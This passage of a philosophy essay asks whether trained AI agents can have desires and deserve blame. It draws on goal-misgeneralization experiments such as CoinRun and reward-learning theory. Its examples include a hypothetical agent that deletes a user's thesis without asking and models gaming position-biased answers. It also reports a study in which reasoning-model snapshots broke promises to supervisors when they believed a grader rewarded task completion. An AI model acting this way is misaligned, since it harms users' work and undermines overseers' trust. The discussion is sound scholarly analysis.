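If Hakli and Mäkelä mean attributability, they must also assume that conduct shows an agent's quality of will only if the agent controlled where that will came from. Altehenger and colleagues think this is implausible. Travis may be ruthless because he had a terrible childhood, or because evil neuroscientists tampered with his brain. Either history might make it unfair to sanction him, but he would be just as ruthless.

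Beth's story supports them. Whatever we think of the dean, Beth is industrious now, since she happily works 84 hours a week, though we don't give her credit for having become so. De Marco and Cyr report that Michael McKenna draws a similar distinction. On his view, people in Beth's position are as responsible as anyone else for what they do afterwards, but ordinary people can also be responsible for the characters they act from.

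Sally's story is harder for Altehenger and colleagues. Her friends would probably say that she wasn't herself on the afternoon of the murder. They would mean that the cruelty was not really hers, as well as that it would be unfair to punish her. If they were right, the killing would not be attributable to her. So besides replying that manipulation cases concern deserved harm, we need to know when a trait belongs to an agent.

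### A trait installed yesterday

Suppose a developer wants its agent to finish jobs faster, so it trains the model further on a few thousand examples in which an agent clears disk space without asking whose files it is deleting. The next day, the agent deletes the thesis. The day after that, following complaints, the developer goes back to the old weights.

This model is more like Sally than like Ernie, because yesterday's training overrode its habit of asking. Its original training started from random weights, so there were no earlier values to override. Some philosophers think Sally is not responsible because the psychologists bypassed her capacities. As De Marco and Cyr point out, this view can't explain why Ernie would not be responsible, since Diana finished her work before he was born. Someone who holds it could therefore excuse the model for yesterday's trait but not for the character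 it got from its original training. Other philosophers think the victim's excuse depends on how the act relates to the manipulator. They might excuse the deletion if the developer wanted files deleted in this way, but not if the trait was an unforeseen side effect.

Even if an agent's history affects whether it can be blamed, that history need not excuse every machine and might only restrict how somebody could build a responsible one. Gudmunsen (2023) concludes in *Artificial Moral Agency* that designed systems generally lack the autonomy that responsibility requires, but that some kinds of design may produce it. Gudmunsen thinks the most promising method is to let artificial agents evolve.

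The trait is only a day old, but that doesn't settle much. New parents and religious converts sometimes change radically without foreseeing or controlling the change, and we don't usually treat their new concerns as somebody else's. The developer's ability to remove the trait doesn't settle much either. Travis would still be ruthless tonight even if a pill could cure him tomorrow. Altehenger and colleagues could hardly object to the trait on this ground anyway, because they rely on how easily engineers could have given Tesber a better desire. Hakli and Mäkelä have the opposite complaint, that the model can't shed the trait on its own because it can't retrain itself in the middle of a task.

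Deep-self theories offer a better test, which is whether conduct fits some privileged part of your psychology. If it does, the conduct is yours. As Gudmunsen explains, Harry Frankfurt takes that part to be your desires about your own desires. A smoker who craves a cigarette is at odds with himself if he wishes he didn't, but not if he is glad of the craving. Other versions of the theory refer to a person's value judgements, plans or cares. None of them takes a person's history into account. Frankfurt wrote that how freely someone acts does "not depend on the origin of the conditions" that lead him to choose. By his test, Beth's new values are fully her own because she approves of them, and so are Sally's.

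Frankfurt's test would exclude Tesber, which has no desires about its desires. But the test seems too strict for attributability, since a vain man who hates his vanity is still vain. Chandra Sripada's account, which ties caring closely to a person's judgements, suggests a more useful standard: a trait belongs to an agent to the extent that it is connected with the rest of what the agent thinks and does.

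We could apply this standard to the retrained model by looking at what else changed. Suppose it deletes files without asking but still checks before emptying a shared mailbox, still advises users to respect other people's work, and tries to recover the thesis once the log shows that the deleted copy was the only one. Then the new habit is isolated, and calling the model callous would be a mistake. But if it also overwrites colleagues' spreadsheets, advises users not to waste time asking permission, and takes the quick option whenever somebody else will suffer the consequences, then the indifference is as much a part of the model as anything else, even though it wasn't there two days ago.

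Tesber's indifference passes this test easily. A trait can be foreign to an agent only if it doesn't fit the agent's other traits. Tesber's only concern on the road is profit, so its indifference has no other concern to conflict with.

The same goes for praise. In a variant of Sally's story, psychologists give Chuck her values and he takes up charitable work. De Marco and Cyr note that many people would give him no credit for it. But if his new kindness affects everything he does, it would be odd to deny that he is now kind. Developers who train models to be considerate are in much the same position as Chuck's psychologists. If an engineered character rules out blame for callousness, it should therefore rule out praise for kindness too.

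### Why organisations might be different

People also design organisations, and we often blame organisations. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company had been sloppy from top to bottom. The company would still have been sloppy if its founders had set it up that way.

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, nevertheless argues that design excuses machines but not organisations. Courtenage distinguishes limiting what an agent can do from controlling what it wants. Suppose someone secretly arranges things so that you can only rob a man or slander him, and you gladly rob him. You may still be to blame, because you may have wanted to rob him. But Courtenage thinks you are not to blame if someone secretly planted your wish to harm him, and that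 a designer controls what a machine wants in the same way.

Courtenage holds that manipulation excuses an agent only when it is total, and that it does not excuse an organisation because the members' free will ensures that the organisation's design never controls it totally. A company's board, for example, can adopt a new environmental policy because its members care about the environment, whatever the founders had in mind. A machine has no people among its parts. Its developers can change it, but they are outside it, and if it changes its own code, the standards it uses to evaluate the change come from the original design.

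Hakli and Mäkelä draw the opposite conclusion from organisations' dependence on people. They think that because an organisation gets its purposes from its members and can act only through them, it is not autonomous and its members bear the ultimate responsibility. This seems at least as reasonable. If a company can do better only because its board members have consciences, that looks like a reason to hold them responsible.

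In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List treats organisations as a special case of AI that runs on people instead of electronics. For List, any entity is fit to be held responsible if it can make moral judgements about its options and respond to them, has the information it needs to do so, and controls which option it takes. Whether a particular company or machine meets these conditions is an empirical question. List also thinks machines could become more autonomous than organisations, since they can run with little or no human participation. Courtenage, by contrast, counts the absence of people inside a machine against its responsibility.

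List compares a machine's designers to parents, who help make their children who they are but normally aren't responsible for what those children do as adults. Parents have much less control than developers, who can restore an earlier version of a system. But List needs the comparison only to show that something can be an agent distinct from whoever made it, and it works for that purpose.

Courtenage concedes that a sufficiently weak design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible, but doesn't say how weak it must be. Courtenage's example is a robot whose designers tell it to make people happy by being happy itself and leave it to learn how. Language models may come closer to such a design than the facial-recognition systems Courtenage discusses, because much of what they learn in training comes from text by people who had no part in designing them.

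This concession, however, has an odd result. Suppose one developer deliberately trains a model to be indifferent to the owners of files, while another produces the same weights by accident. The accidental model was designed less deliberately, so it would have less of an excuse, even though the two models are identical. The two cases differ only in what they show about the developers.

### Blaming the designer as well

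Altehenger and colleagues say that blaming Tesber is compatible with blaming its designers and users. List likewise holds that people can be responsible for what a machine does if they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it, and that the machine may be responsible too.

People can think badly of the machine without thinking any better of the people responsible for it. The mock jurors could give the AI more of the fault only by giving somebody else less, because they were dividing 100% between the parties, but bad opinions have no fixed total. If a father brings up his son to despise the neighbours, and the son burns down their shed, the son's contempt doesn't make the father's any milder. Similarly, the attitude of an agent trained to delete files without asking could be the same whether its developer was callous, because it knew that people would lose their work and didn't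 mind, or merely careless, because it never thought about the files' owners.

De Marco and Cyr discuss the worry that blaming a manipulator distorts our judgement of the victim. One way to check is to remove the manipulator, as they do in a variant of Sally's story where an electromagnetic storm changes a woman called Natalie in much the same way overnight, and she kills her neighbour. If you would excuse Natalie too, you are probably not excusing Sally just because you blame the psychologists. We could likewise imagine that the agent got its character because somebody accidentally mislabelled a file of training examples. If we would call that agent indifferent, we should also call it indifferent if its developer gave it that character on purpose.

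Compensation is different, because the colleague needs to receive it only once, so whatever one party pays, another doesn't have to. List warns against letting people escape liability by delegating risky decisions to AI, and proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or their legal representatives take on the responsibility, possibly with assets or insurance to cover any harm. Without such an arrangement, an agent has no money to pay for a lost thesis, so its callousness is no reason to reduce what the developer owes.

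## Whether training gives a system desires of its own

We can call Tesber ruthless only if it really wants profit, which we have assumed so far. Whether a trained system can want anything depends on what wanting is. Altehenger and colleagues consider four theories of desire and argue that some machines have desires on three of them, and possibly on the fourth. They spend less time on which desires a machine would have on each theory, but this matters just as much for blame, because a taxi that wants only profit is worse than one that wants to spare pedestrians and is bad at it.

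### A disposition to act

On the most popular theory, a desire is a disposition to act. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote Robert Stalnaker's version, on which you want something if you are disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if your beliefs were true. Someone who wants coffee and thinks the café on the corner is open will tend to walk there, even if it closed last week. A desire is intrinsic if it doesn't depend on a more basic one.

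Tesber seems to meet this condition. It tends to do whatever it represents as an efficient way of making profit, and this tendency doesn't derive from a more basic one. You might object that Tesber has no beliefs, because real beliefs help to produce speech and Tesber doesn't speak. Altehenger and colleagues reply that, by this standard, most animals, babies and people with severe aphasia would have no desires either.

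A thermostat is a harder case, since it is disposed to switch on the boiler when the house is cold. But the theory requires a disposition to take whatever means the system represents as effective, and a thermostat represents no means. It would respond to the cold in the same way even if the boiler were broken and an electric heater stood next to it. This is roughly the distinction Altehenger and colleagues need between thermostats and taxis, though it is a matter of degree, and a taxi that had learned only three manoeuvres would be fairly close to a thermostat.

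Language-model agents can meet the condition for reasons that have little to do with training. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe Smallville, a simulated town where a language model runs each inhabitant and a program stores the inhabitant's observations and plans as text. One inhabitant, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited everyone in town, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into the plan. This inhabitant has a disposition to bring about a party, but the disposition would probably vanish if you deleted the line of text stating that goal.

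*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) distinguishes "in-context" states, which disappear in a new conversation without the text that produced them, from "lasting" states, which persist because they are in the weights. A desire that training gave the model would have to be lasting. Dispositions in the weights remain when learning stops, so on this theory a released model can have desires.

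### A function

On the teleofunctional theory, a desire is a state whose function is to cause a certain kind of behaviour. Evolution can supply a function. Hearts, for example, have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts did so and helped their owners survive. Machines have no evolutionary history, but Altehenger and colleagues point out that most defenders of the theory let design or learning supply the function too. If only evolution could supply it, even an android that processed information exactly as we do would have no desires.

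Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that only some kinds of learning give a system goals. AlexNet, an early image classifier, learned from labelled pictures, and its answers had no effect on which picture it saw next. Some of its internal states acquired the function of indicating pandas, but AlexNet itself had no goal. A system that learns from reward has to deal with the effects of its own actions. It may have to learn to take an action that brings no immediate reward because it leads to more reward later. Butlin thinks that this kind of learning history gives the whole system a goal.

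By this standard, a language model trained only to predict text has no goals, because its predictions in training never changed the text it was given next. A model trained with rewards to finish long tasks using tools does seem to have them, because each command it issued changed what it faced next.

Butlin's view has an odd consequence for blame. Suppose an engineer records what Tesber does in millions of situations and trains a second taxi to copy it, treating the recorded action as the correct answer each time. The copy runs people over in the same dark lanes, but Butlin holds that it isn't an agent, because its training was never sensitive to the consequences of actions. Altehenger and colleagues, who think the source of ruthlessness doesn't matter, could accept this only by adding that the source of a taxi's behaviour determines whether it can be ruthless at all. That position is consistent,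 but the dispositional theory suits them much better.

### Reward learning

The reward theory deserves the most attention because Arpaly and Schroeder defend it in the same book from which Altehenger and colleagues take their principle of blame. On this theory, to want something for its own sake is to have a reward system that responds to representations of it in a way that makes a positive learning signal more likely.

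Altehenger and colleagues illustrate this with Louis, who is dancing with Ella. She moves her left foot forward, he moves his right foot back, and she smiles. When he sees her smile, his brain releases a signal that strengthens the connection between seeing that movement and making that step, so he is more likely to step back when she moves that foot again. Louis wants people to smile at him because his brain responds to smiles in this way. His tendency to do things that make people smile is an effect of the desire, whereas on the dispositional theory it would be the desire itself.

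The smile has to be at least slightly unexpected, or Louis has nothing to learn from it. Computer scientists express the same idea as a prediction error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $s$ is the situation before an action, $s'$ is the situation after it, and $r$ is the reward received between them. $V(s)$ is the system's current estimate of the total reward it will collect from $s$ onwards, with later rewards reduced according to a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The error $\delta$ is positive when things go better than the system estimated.

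Suppose Tesber is waiting in the queue at an airport, and its estimate for that situation is 10. It takes a passenger who pays 4 to a suburb, where its estimate is also 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the error is

$$\delta = 4 + 0.9 \times 10 - 10 = 3$$

The learning program then moves the old estimate a small part of the way toward the new one, say a tenth, so the value of the queue rises from 10 to 10.3. The action Tesber took there also becomes a little more likely. If the passenger had paid only 1, the error would have been zero and nothing would have changed.

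The change can then spread to earlier situations. Suppose the estimate for the road to the airport is 9. Driving along it earns no reward, but on the next trip the error is $0 + 0.9 \times 10.3 - 9 = 0.27$, so heading for the airport also becomes more likely. Butlin describes the same process for a version of the method that estimates the value of actions instead of situations.

Altehenger and colleagues conclude that, on the reward theory, the many machines that learn like this have intrinsic desires. On that theory, a game character that learns from a player's positive feedback wants positive feedback, and Tesber wants profit if profit produces its learning signal.

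One difficulty is that Louis's reward system is in his head, whereas a language model's is normally in the training program. So the model meets the condition only together with the training program. We could perhaps accept an agent whose parts are spread over several computers, but after training, developers release the model without the reward system.

### When the learning stops

Once training ends and the weights are fixed, no program computes a prediction error, and nothing that happens to the model changes the strength of its connections. On a strict reading of the reward theory, the model then loses any intrinsic desires it had in training.

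It is hard to believe that a system can be callous only while it is still learning. Suppose Tesber is still learning on Monday, when it runs a man over. Engineers then restore the weights it had just before that trip and switch the learning off, and on Wednesday it runs over another man in an identical lane. The same computation led to both deaths, because a learning signal comes only after the action it rewards. Butlin's slides for a talk, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, make the same point about simple networks, where the reward comes after the network has processed its input and so can't affect that processing. If only Monday's killing could be callous, callousness would depend on a mechanism that played no part in causing it.

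A defender of the theory could answer that desires persist even when they are inactive. While Louis is asleep, he still wants people to smile at him, and a released model would still produce learning signals if its developer reconnected it to a training program. But the developer could connect the same weights to a program that rewards profit or to one that rewards sparing pedestrians, so nothing about the model determines which of these it wants.

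Systems with fixed weights can sometimes still learn from their input. In his slides, Butlin mentions algorithm distillation, in which a network receives a record of its earlier actions and rewards as part of its input and adjusts its behavior in response. A coding agent that reads in its log that a test failed and tries something else may be doing something similar. If a state inside the network acts as a learning signal, the reward theory could apply even to a released model. But the agent might just infer from the log what to try next, so we can't assume that it has such a state.

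In the 2022 paper, Butlin considers systems that engineers have "frozen" after training. If agency requires the ability to learn, these systems stop being agents once frozen. Butlin prefers the view that they remain agents because their outputs still result from the right kind of learning. This seems right, but it doesn't show that they still have desires in Arpaly and Schroeder's sense.

If a drug blocked Louis's learning signals for one evening and had no other effect, he would dance as before and try just as hard to please Ella. It would be strange to say that he no longer wanted her to smile. In a real brain, the dopamine system involved in learning also affects motivation in the moment, so a real drug might well weaken his desire. But it would do so by changing his disposition to act, which is what desire is under the dispositional theory.

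Altehenger and colleagues could therefore drop Arpaly and Schroeder's theory of desire and keep their principle of blame. The principle requires intrinsic desires, which a dispositional theory can account for. But we would then have to work out what a system wants from how it would act in a range of circumstances, not from the reward.

### Whether wanting requires feeling

On the remaining theory, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when you come to believe it has happened. Altehenger and colleagues attribute a view of this kind to Galen Strawson, P. F. Strawson's son. On this view, machines have no desires if they can't feel anything. Altehenger and colleagues think it is an open question whether machines can feel, because nobody knows which physical or functional properties are sufficient for feeling.

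Fixed weights are less of an obstacle here. In the slides, Butlin asks which states could be pleasant or unpleasant if the system were conscious. Roughly, such a state would have to evaluate something present or imagined and motivate a matching response, such as pursuing or avoiding it. A reward that arrives after the network has finished processing can't do this. The value network in AlphaGo, the program that beat leading Go players, is a better candidate. During a game, it rates possible future positions without needing a reward, and these ratings affect which move AlphaGo makes.

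Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that desire requires feeling. They think someone could act from duty without any pleasure, and that we could know visiting aliens had desires before we knew whether they were conscious. Cappelen and Dever also reject the argument that language models can't have desires because they can't feel pleasure.

We can use Travis to test whether the requirement matters for blame. Suppose he stopped enjoying money years ago. He feels nothing when a passenger pays or when he loses a fare, but he still runs the man over to save time. He would be no less callous, because something still drives him to put the fare before the man's life. Someone who accepts the feeling theory might not call this a desire for the money, but that wouldn't excuse Travis.

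### Whether a system pursues its reward

If Tesber's designers reward it for profit, it may seem obvious that it wants profit. Sripada takes roughly this view in the talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*. In this view, the reward function sets what the agent seeks for its own sake, and learning can't change that function because it is the standard by which learning measures success. If the function favours cheese over grapes, an agent that knows where its actions lead and makes no mistakes will always choose cheese. Sripada concludes that an agent with a bad reward function isn't truly responsible for its bad actions, and that the same would be true of us if our brains work this way.

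*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues almost the opposite. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and these need not be about reward. If you go out for pizza with friends and enjoy it, your brain may strengthen thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby". This makes you want reward itself only if you were already thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be. Likewise, if a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, this strengthens the robot's tendency to spot rubbish and pick it up. The robot may later find out what the button does, but it has never acted to get the button pressed, so Turner sees no reason why the robot would press it.

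Mathematical proofs show that some learning methods end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner replies that these proofs assume far more exploration than any real system carries out. If the proofs applied to people, your brain's learning would eventually send you across the world to take the most rewarding drug. Sripada's point about cheese therefore holds for an ideal learner, while Turner is describing the policies that training actually produces. Turner's argument covers only methods that reinforce actions directly, without learning a model of the world, but these include common ways of training language models.

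### The coin and the wall

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a policy can capably pursue something other than what its training rewarded. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received 10 points for reaching the coin and no other reward. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all of which had the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

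When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin as its example of a system drawing the wrong lesson from training.

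An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. In a later replication in *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a script that just moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in plain view behind it.

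Another of Langosco and colleagues' games shows how an agent can put a means ahead of the goal it served. The agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests instead, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it had.

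A machine could end up with better motives than its reward would suggest. A self-driving taxi rewarded only for profit might learn to brake for pedestrians because collisions are expensive, and then keep braking even when a collision wouldn't reduce its profit. If so, it might have acquired some concern for pedestrians, or at least a good habit, from an entirely selfish reward. A developer could just as easily reward kindness and produce a system that has none.

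The theories of desire also differ on what the CoinRun agent wants. On the dispositional theory, it most naturally counts as wanting to go right. On the teleofunctional theory, it probably wants the coin, since its habit of going right survived training only because it led to coins, so an agent stuck at the wall is failing to get what it wants. On the reward theory, it wanted the coin during training, if it wanted anything, and now wants nothing.

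Such a disagreement could decide whether we blame a self-driving taxi. Suppose a developer rewards the taxi for sparing pedestrians, but every pedestrian in training is standing up. The taxi learns to stop for upright figures and later runs over a man lying in the road. If it wanted to spare people and failed to recognise one, it has an excuse, but if it only ever wanted to avoid upright figures, it had no concern for people.

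The dispositional theory doesn't settle this by itself, because a good desire with a false belief can explain the same behaviour as a true belief with no good desire. Evidence from inside the system can help. Langosco and colleagues trained an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates the value $V(s)$ of each situation. If the agent wanted the coin but was wrong about where to find it, we might expect the critic's estimate to rise when a coin came into view. Over 950 images, the coin made no discernible difference to the estimate.

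### A goal or a habit

Perhaps the agent doesn't want to go right either, and has only learned to press certain buttons when it sees certain things. A recent experiment with a language model strengthens this suspicion. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model that was trained on questions whose correct answer was always option A, and that learned to choose answers by their position. The paper compares this with the coin case, but few people would say that the model had come to desire the letter A.

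Psychologists use a test called outcome devaluation to tell goals from habits in animals. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets unattractive, for example by feeding the rat some away from the lever and then making it ill. They return it to the lever but deliver no pellets, so that it can't learn anything new about pressing. If the rat was pressing to get pellets, it should now press less, but if it presses as much as before, pressing has become a habit.

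The CoinRun agent can't take this test. Its weights are fixed and it sees one frame at a time with no memory, so it has no way to learn that the right-hand end has become worthless. But Langosco and colleagues ran a relevant experiment in which they made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions just in front of the wall, where the coin used to be, yet the actor went straight through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic's estimates are used only to train the actor and don't affect its moves during play. So if we count the critic as part of the agent, the agent left the situation it rated most highly, which looks more like habit than desire.

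On the other hand, the agent coped with an enormous variety of levels, which no fixed sequence of moves could do. Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal measure of goal-directedness. It compares how probable a path would be if an agent pursuing some goal produced it with how probable it would be if a "device" did, meaning a fixed rule for responding to what is in front of it. On a grid of 20 by 20 squares, the measure gave a path to the goal's former location a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, and gave 0.07 to a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route.

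However, the researchers generated these paths themselves and never applied the measure to CoinRun, and they admit that it quickly becomes impossible to compute in complex environments. The measure would also miss some habits. For example, a table could list, for each of the 400 squares, the next move on the shortest route to one corner. Following the table would be about as pure a habit as anyone could build, but it would produce exactly the same paths as an agent that wanted to reach the corner.

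In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) describes a planning method called R-Max, which keeps one table of where each action leads and another of how much reward each situation brings, and looks several steps ahead before it acts. Unlike a system that doesn't plan, it could stop heading for the corner on its next move, with no further practice, if you changed the reward there to zero. Butlin argues that systems that search ahead in this way are capable of something we can reasonably call acting for reasons.

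We could test Tesber along these lines. Schulz and Scheuber note that one advantage of machines as experimental subjects is that researchers can compare a changed system with an identical copy left unchanged. We would take two copies of Tesber and tell one that the company now pays the same for a night shift however many trips it makes. Then we would watch how each drives at night. If the informed copy stopped hurrying, it had been hurrying for profit. If it hurried as much as the other, either it couldn't use the information or its haste was a habit. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly warns that failure on a behavioural test may reflect a lack of ability, not the lack of a goal.

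If the haste was a habit, running the man over was no longer a way of getting anything Tesber wanted, so Arpaly and Schroeder's principle wouldn't apply. We blame people for habits such as never checking their mirrors largely because someone who cared more would have broken the habit, but a taxi with fixed weights and no memory can't break a habit.

### What language models learn to pursue

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran something close to a devaluation test on language models. They used snapshots from a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run rewarded capability and included no safety training. They further trained two copies of each snapshot on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader (the automated process that scores a model's outputs) that rewards finishing the task, while company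 leaders prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

The researchers then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task. They measured how often it broke the promise, in about 300 attempts per condition:

| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
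|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A habit of finishing tasks can't explain the difference between 87% and 9%, because the documents changed what the late snapshot believed about the grader without giving it any practice at breaking or keeping promises. The sick rat likewise got no practice with the lever. In an experiment on another model, training it to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

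Reward training seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in particular. The early snapshot had been given matching documents but responded much less. In a set of coding tests, reward training also made comparatively little difference to how models chose between authorities other than the grader. These results are evidence against a sceptic who could say that documents about graders only lead a model to write like an AI that obeys graders. Schulz and Scheuber raise a similar worry about language models in general, because the models are trained on so many descriptions of how people and machines behave.

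This is a problem for Turner's argument, but a smaller one than it seems. By Turner's definition, a reward optimizer reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward, and Højmark and colleagues' promise test doesn't offer that choice. Turner also wrote in 2022 that the argument didn't yet account for systems that begin as language models. Such a model has been trained on text about rewards and graders before its reward training starts, so, like the diner who thinks about how rewarding the pizza will be, it can already produce the kind of reasoning about reward that training might strengthen.

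Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means, for instance to avoid modification. We therefore can't say that the late snapshot desires approval intrinsically. But blame can also rest on a missing desire, and the experiment is more informative about that. The late snapshot's honesty depended on the grader much as Tesber's braking depends on witnesses. If the snapshot had strongly wanted to keep its promises for their own sake, a belief about the grader shouldn't have made it break them nearly ten times as often.

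## How well attributed beliefs and goals predict conduct

Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about graders and inferred what it wanted from how its choices shifted. On one theory of mind, having beliefs and desires just means supporting inferences of this kind. If this theory is right, we can find out whether a system is indifferent to people by checking how well the assumption that it is indifferent predicts its behavior.

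### Interpretationism

The theory is called interpretationism, and its best-known defenders are the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Davidson started from the problem of understanding a stranger whose language you don't know. Suppose you see her pick up an umbrella. She may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want some shade. Any single action fits many combinations of belief and desire, so you have to find the combination that makes the best sense of everything she does, assuming she is mostly reasonable. Dennett called predicting behaviour this way the intentional stance. He contrasted it with predicting from physics and with predicting from design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven because somebody set it for seven.

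Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote a view from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions "sufficiently well" by supposing that it has them and is rational. This fits Altehenger and colleagues' account of blame, which requires that an act make sense given what the agent wants and doesn't want.

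Dennett holds, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe his view, that talk of beliefs and desires has to explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. This is his reply to the worry that the theory is too generous because a thermostat behaves as if it wanted the room at 20°C and believed that it was colder. Anyone who knows that a thermostat is a switch that closes below 20°C gains nothing by adding a desire and a belief. With a language model, nobody can work out the next command by following billions of weights, and knowing that its developers trained it to produce highly rated replies isn't enough to predict whether it will delete a particular folder. Tesber is an intermediate case, since an engineer could predict its route from the planner's costs and probabilities. But those numbers already play the role of desires and beliefs, so the engineer's description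 is hardly an alternative to ours.

Ned Block raised an objection that is harder to answer. He imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Its behaviour could be as predictable from beliefs and desires as a person's, yet few people would say that it had any. An interpretationist can accept that the machine has beliefs and desires, odd as that seems, or add a condition about its internal workings. The second option brings the theory closer to Goldstein and Levinstein, who look for internal representations as well as dispositions to act. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that matching a model's internal features to beliefs and desires is too fragile, and that the attributions should rest on behaviour. Even in the Othello experiment, the researchers relied on the model's moves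 to confirm what its activations represented.

### One number behind sixteen answers

We should measure beliefs and desires separately if we can, as the umbrella example shows. If we could find out whether the agent that deleted the thesis believed there was a backup, we could infer more about what it wanted.

Smolin and Wilder tested whether beliefs predict what nine language models do. They used three kinds of problem, each with an unknown fact:

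- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given a short profile from a US health survey;
- whether a certain player is a werewolf, given a transcript of the party game Werewolf, in which most players are trying to identify the hidden werewolves;
- whether people in a social science experiment gave higher answers on average under one condition than under another.

There were 500 cases of each kind, and for each case the researchers collected 16 answers from every model. Three questions asked how likely the fact was, as a number, as one of five ranges, and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these left the standard to the model, and twelve specified it. For example, one prompt asked the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least one in three. Another offered a bet that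 would gain two points if the patient had the disease and lose one if not, and another prompt counted a missed case as twice as bad as a needless test. Someone who only wanted the best expected result would decide the same way in all three. The remaining prompts repeated this pattern for thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

The researchers hypothesized that all 16 answers to a case depend on a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief. They used some of the cases to estimate how each kind of answer depended on $z$. In new cases, they inferred $z$ from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then inferred $z$ from the decisions alone and used it to predict the likelihood answers.

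For decisions with a stated standard, one version of their model was

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a=1) = \alpha + \beta\,[\operatorname{logit}(z) - \operatorname{logit}(\tau)]$$

Here $a=1$ means the model takes the action, $\tau$ is the threshold in the prompt, and $\operatorname{logit}(p)$ is the natural logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$. The number $\alpha$ measures the model's general leaning for or against acting, and $\beta$ how sharply its decision depends on the belief.

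Suppose a model is 60% confident that a patient has the disease, the threshold is a third, $\alpha$ is 0 and $\beta$ is 2. The odds are 1.5 for the belief and 0.5 for the threshold, with logarithms of 0.405 and −0.693. The difference is 1.099. Multiplying it by $\beta$ gives 2.197, so the probability of screening is $1/(1+e^{-2.197})$, or about 0.9. If $\beta$ were only 0.5, the same belief would give a probability of 0.63, and the model's decisions would look fairly erratic. If $\beta$ were 10, the model would almost certainly screen.

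For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models were much less predictable.

A flexible enough statistical method can fit almost any data it is given, so predicting new data is a more important test. The researchers estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from two of the wordings and two of the subjects, then predicted decisions for the third wording in the third subject. For the best models, the predictions still accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. Allowing a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the fit. Asking these models for a probability gave more than 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers combined.

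Weaker models often needed more confidence to act when the prompt described the same decision as a bet. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models still have degrees of belief but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities, which also seems true of most people.

These results affect whether "it didn't know" can excuse a machine. The excuse makes sense only if the machine can know or believe things, and capable models now seem able to. We could copy the deletion agent's log up to the deletion command and ask the model, in several ways, how likely it was that a backup existed. If its estimates and bets all implied a 2% chance, we could reject the suggestion that it had assumed the thesis was safe.

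These results are much weaker evidence of quality of will, because in twelve of the thirteen decisions the prompt supplied the threshold or the payoffs. A model that follows them shows that it can act on somebody else's priorities. Only the open question of whether to screen this patient left room for the model's own priorities. A model that recommended screening at any probability above 5% would be treating a missed case as 19 times as bad as a needless test. We might take that as a measure of its regard for patients, but it might equally have picked up the standard from medical guidelines. Smolin and Wilder estimated a threshold for this question too, but they were studying the model's beliefs rather than its concern for patients.

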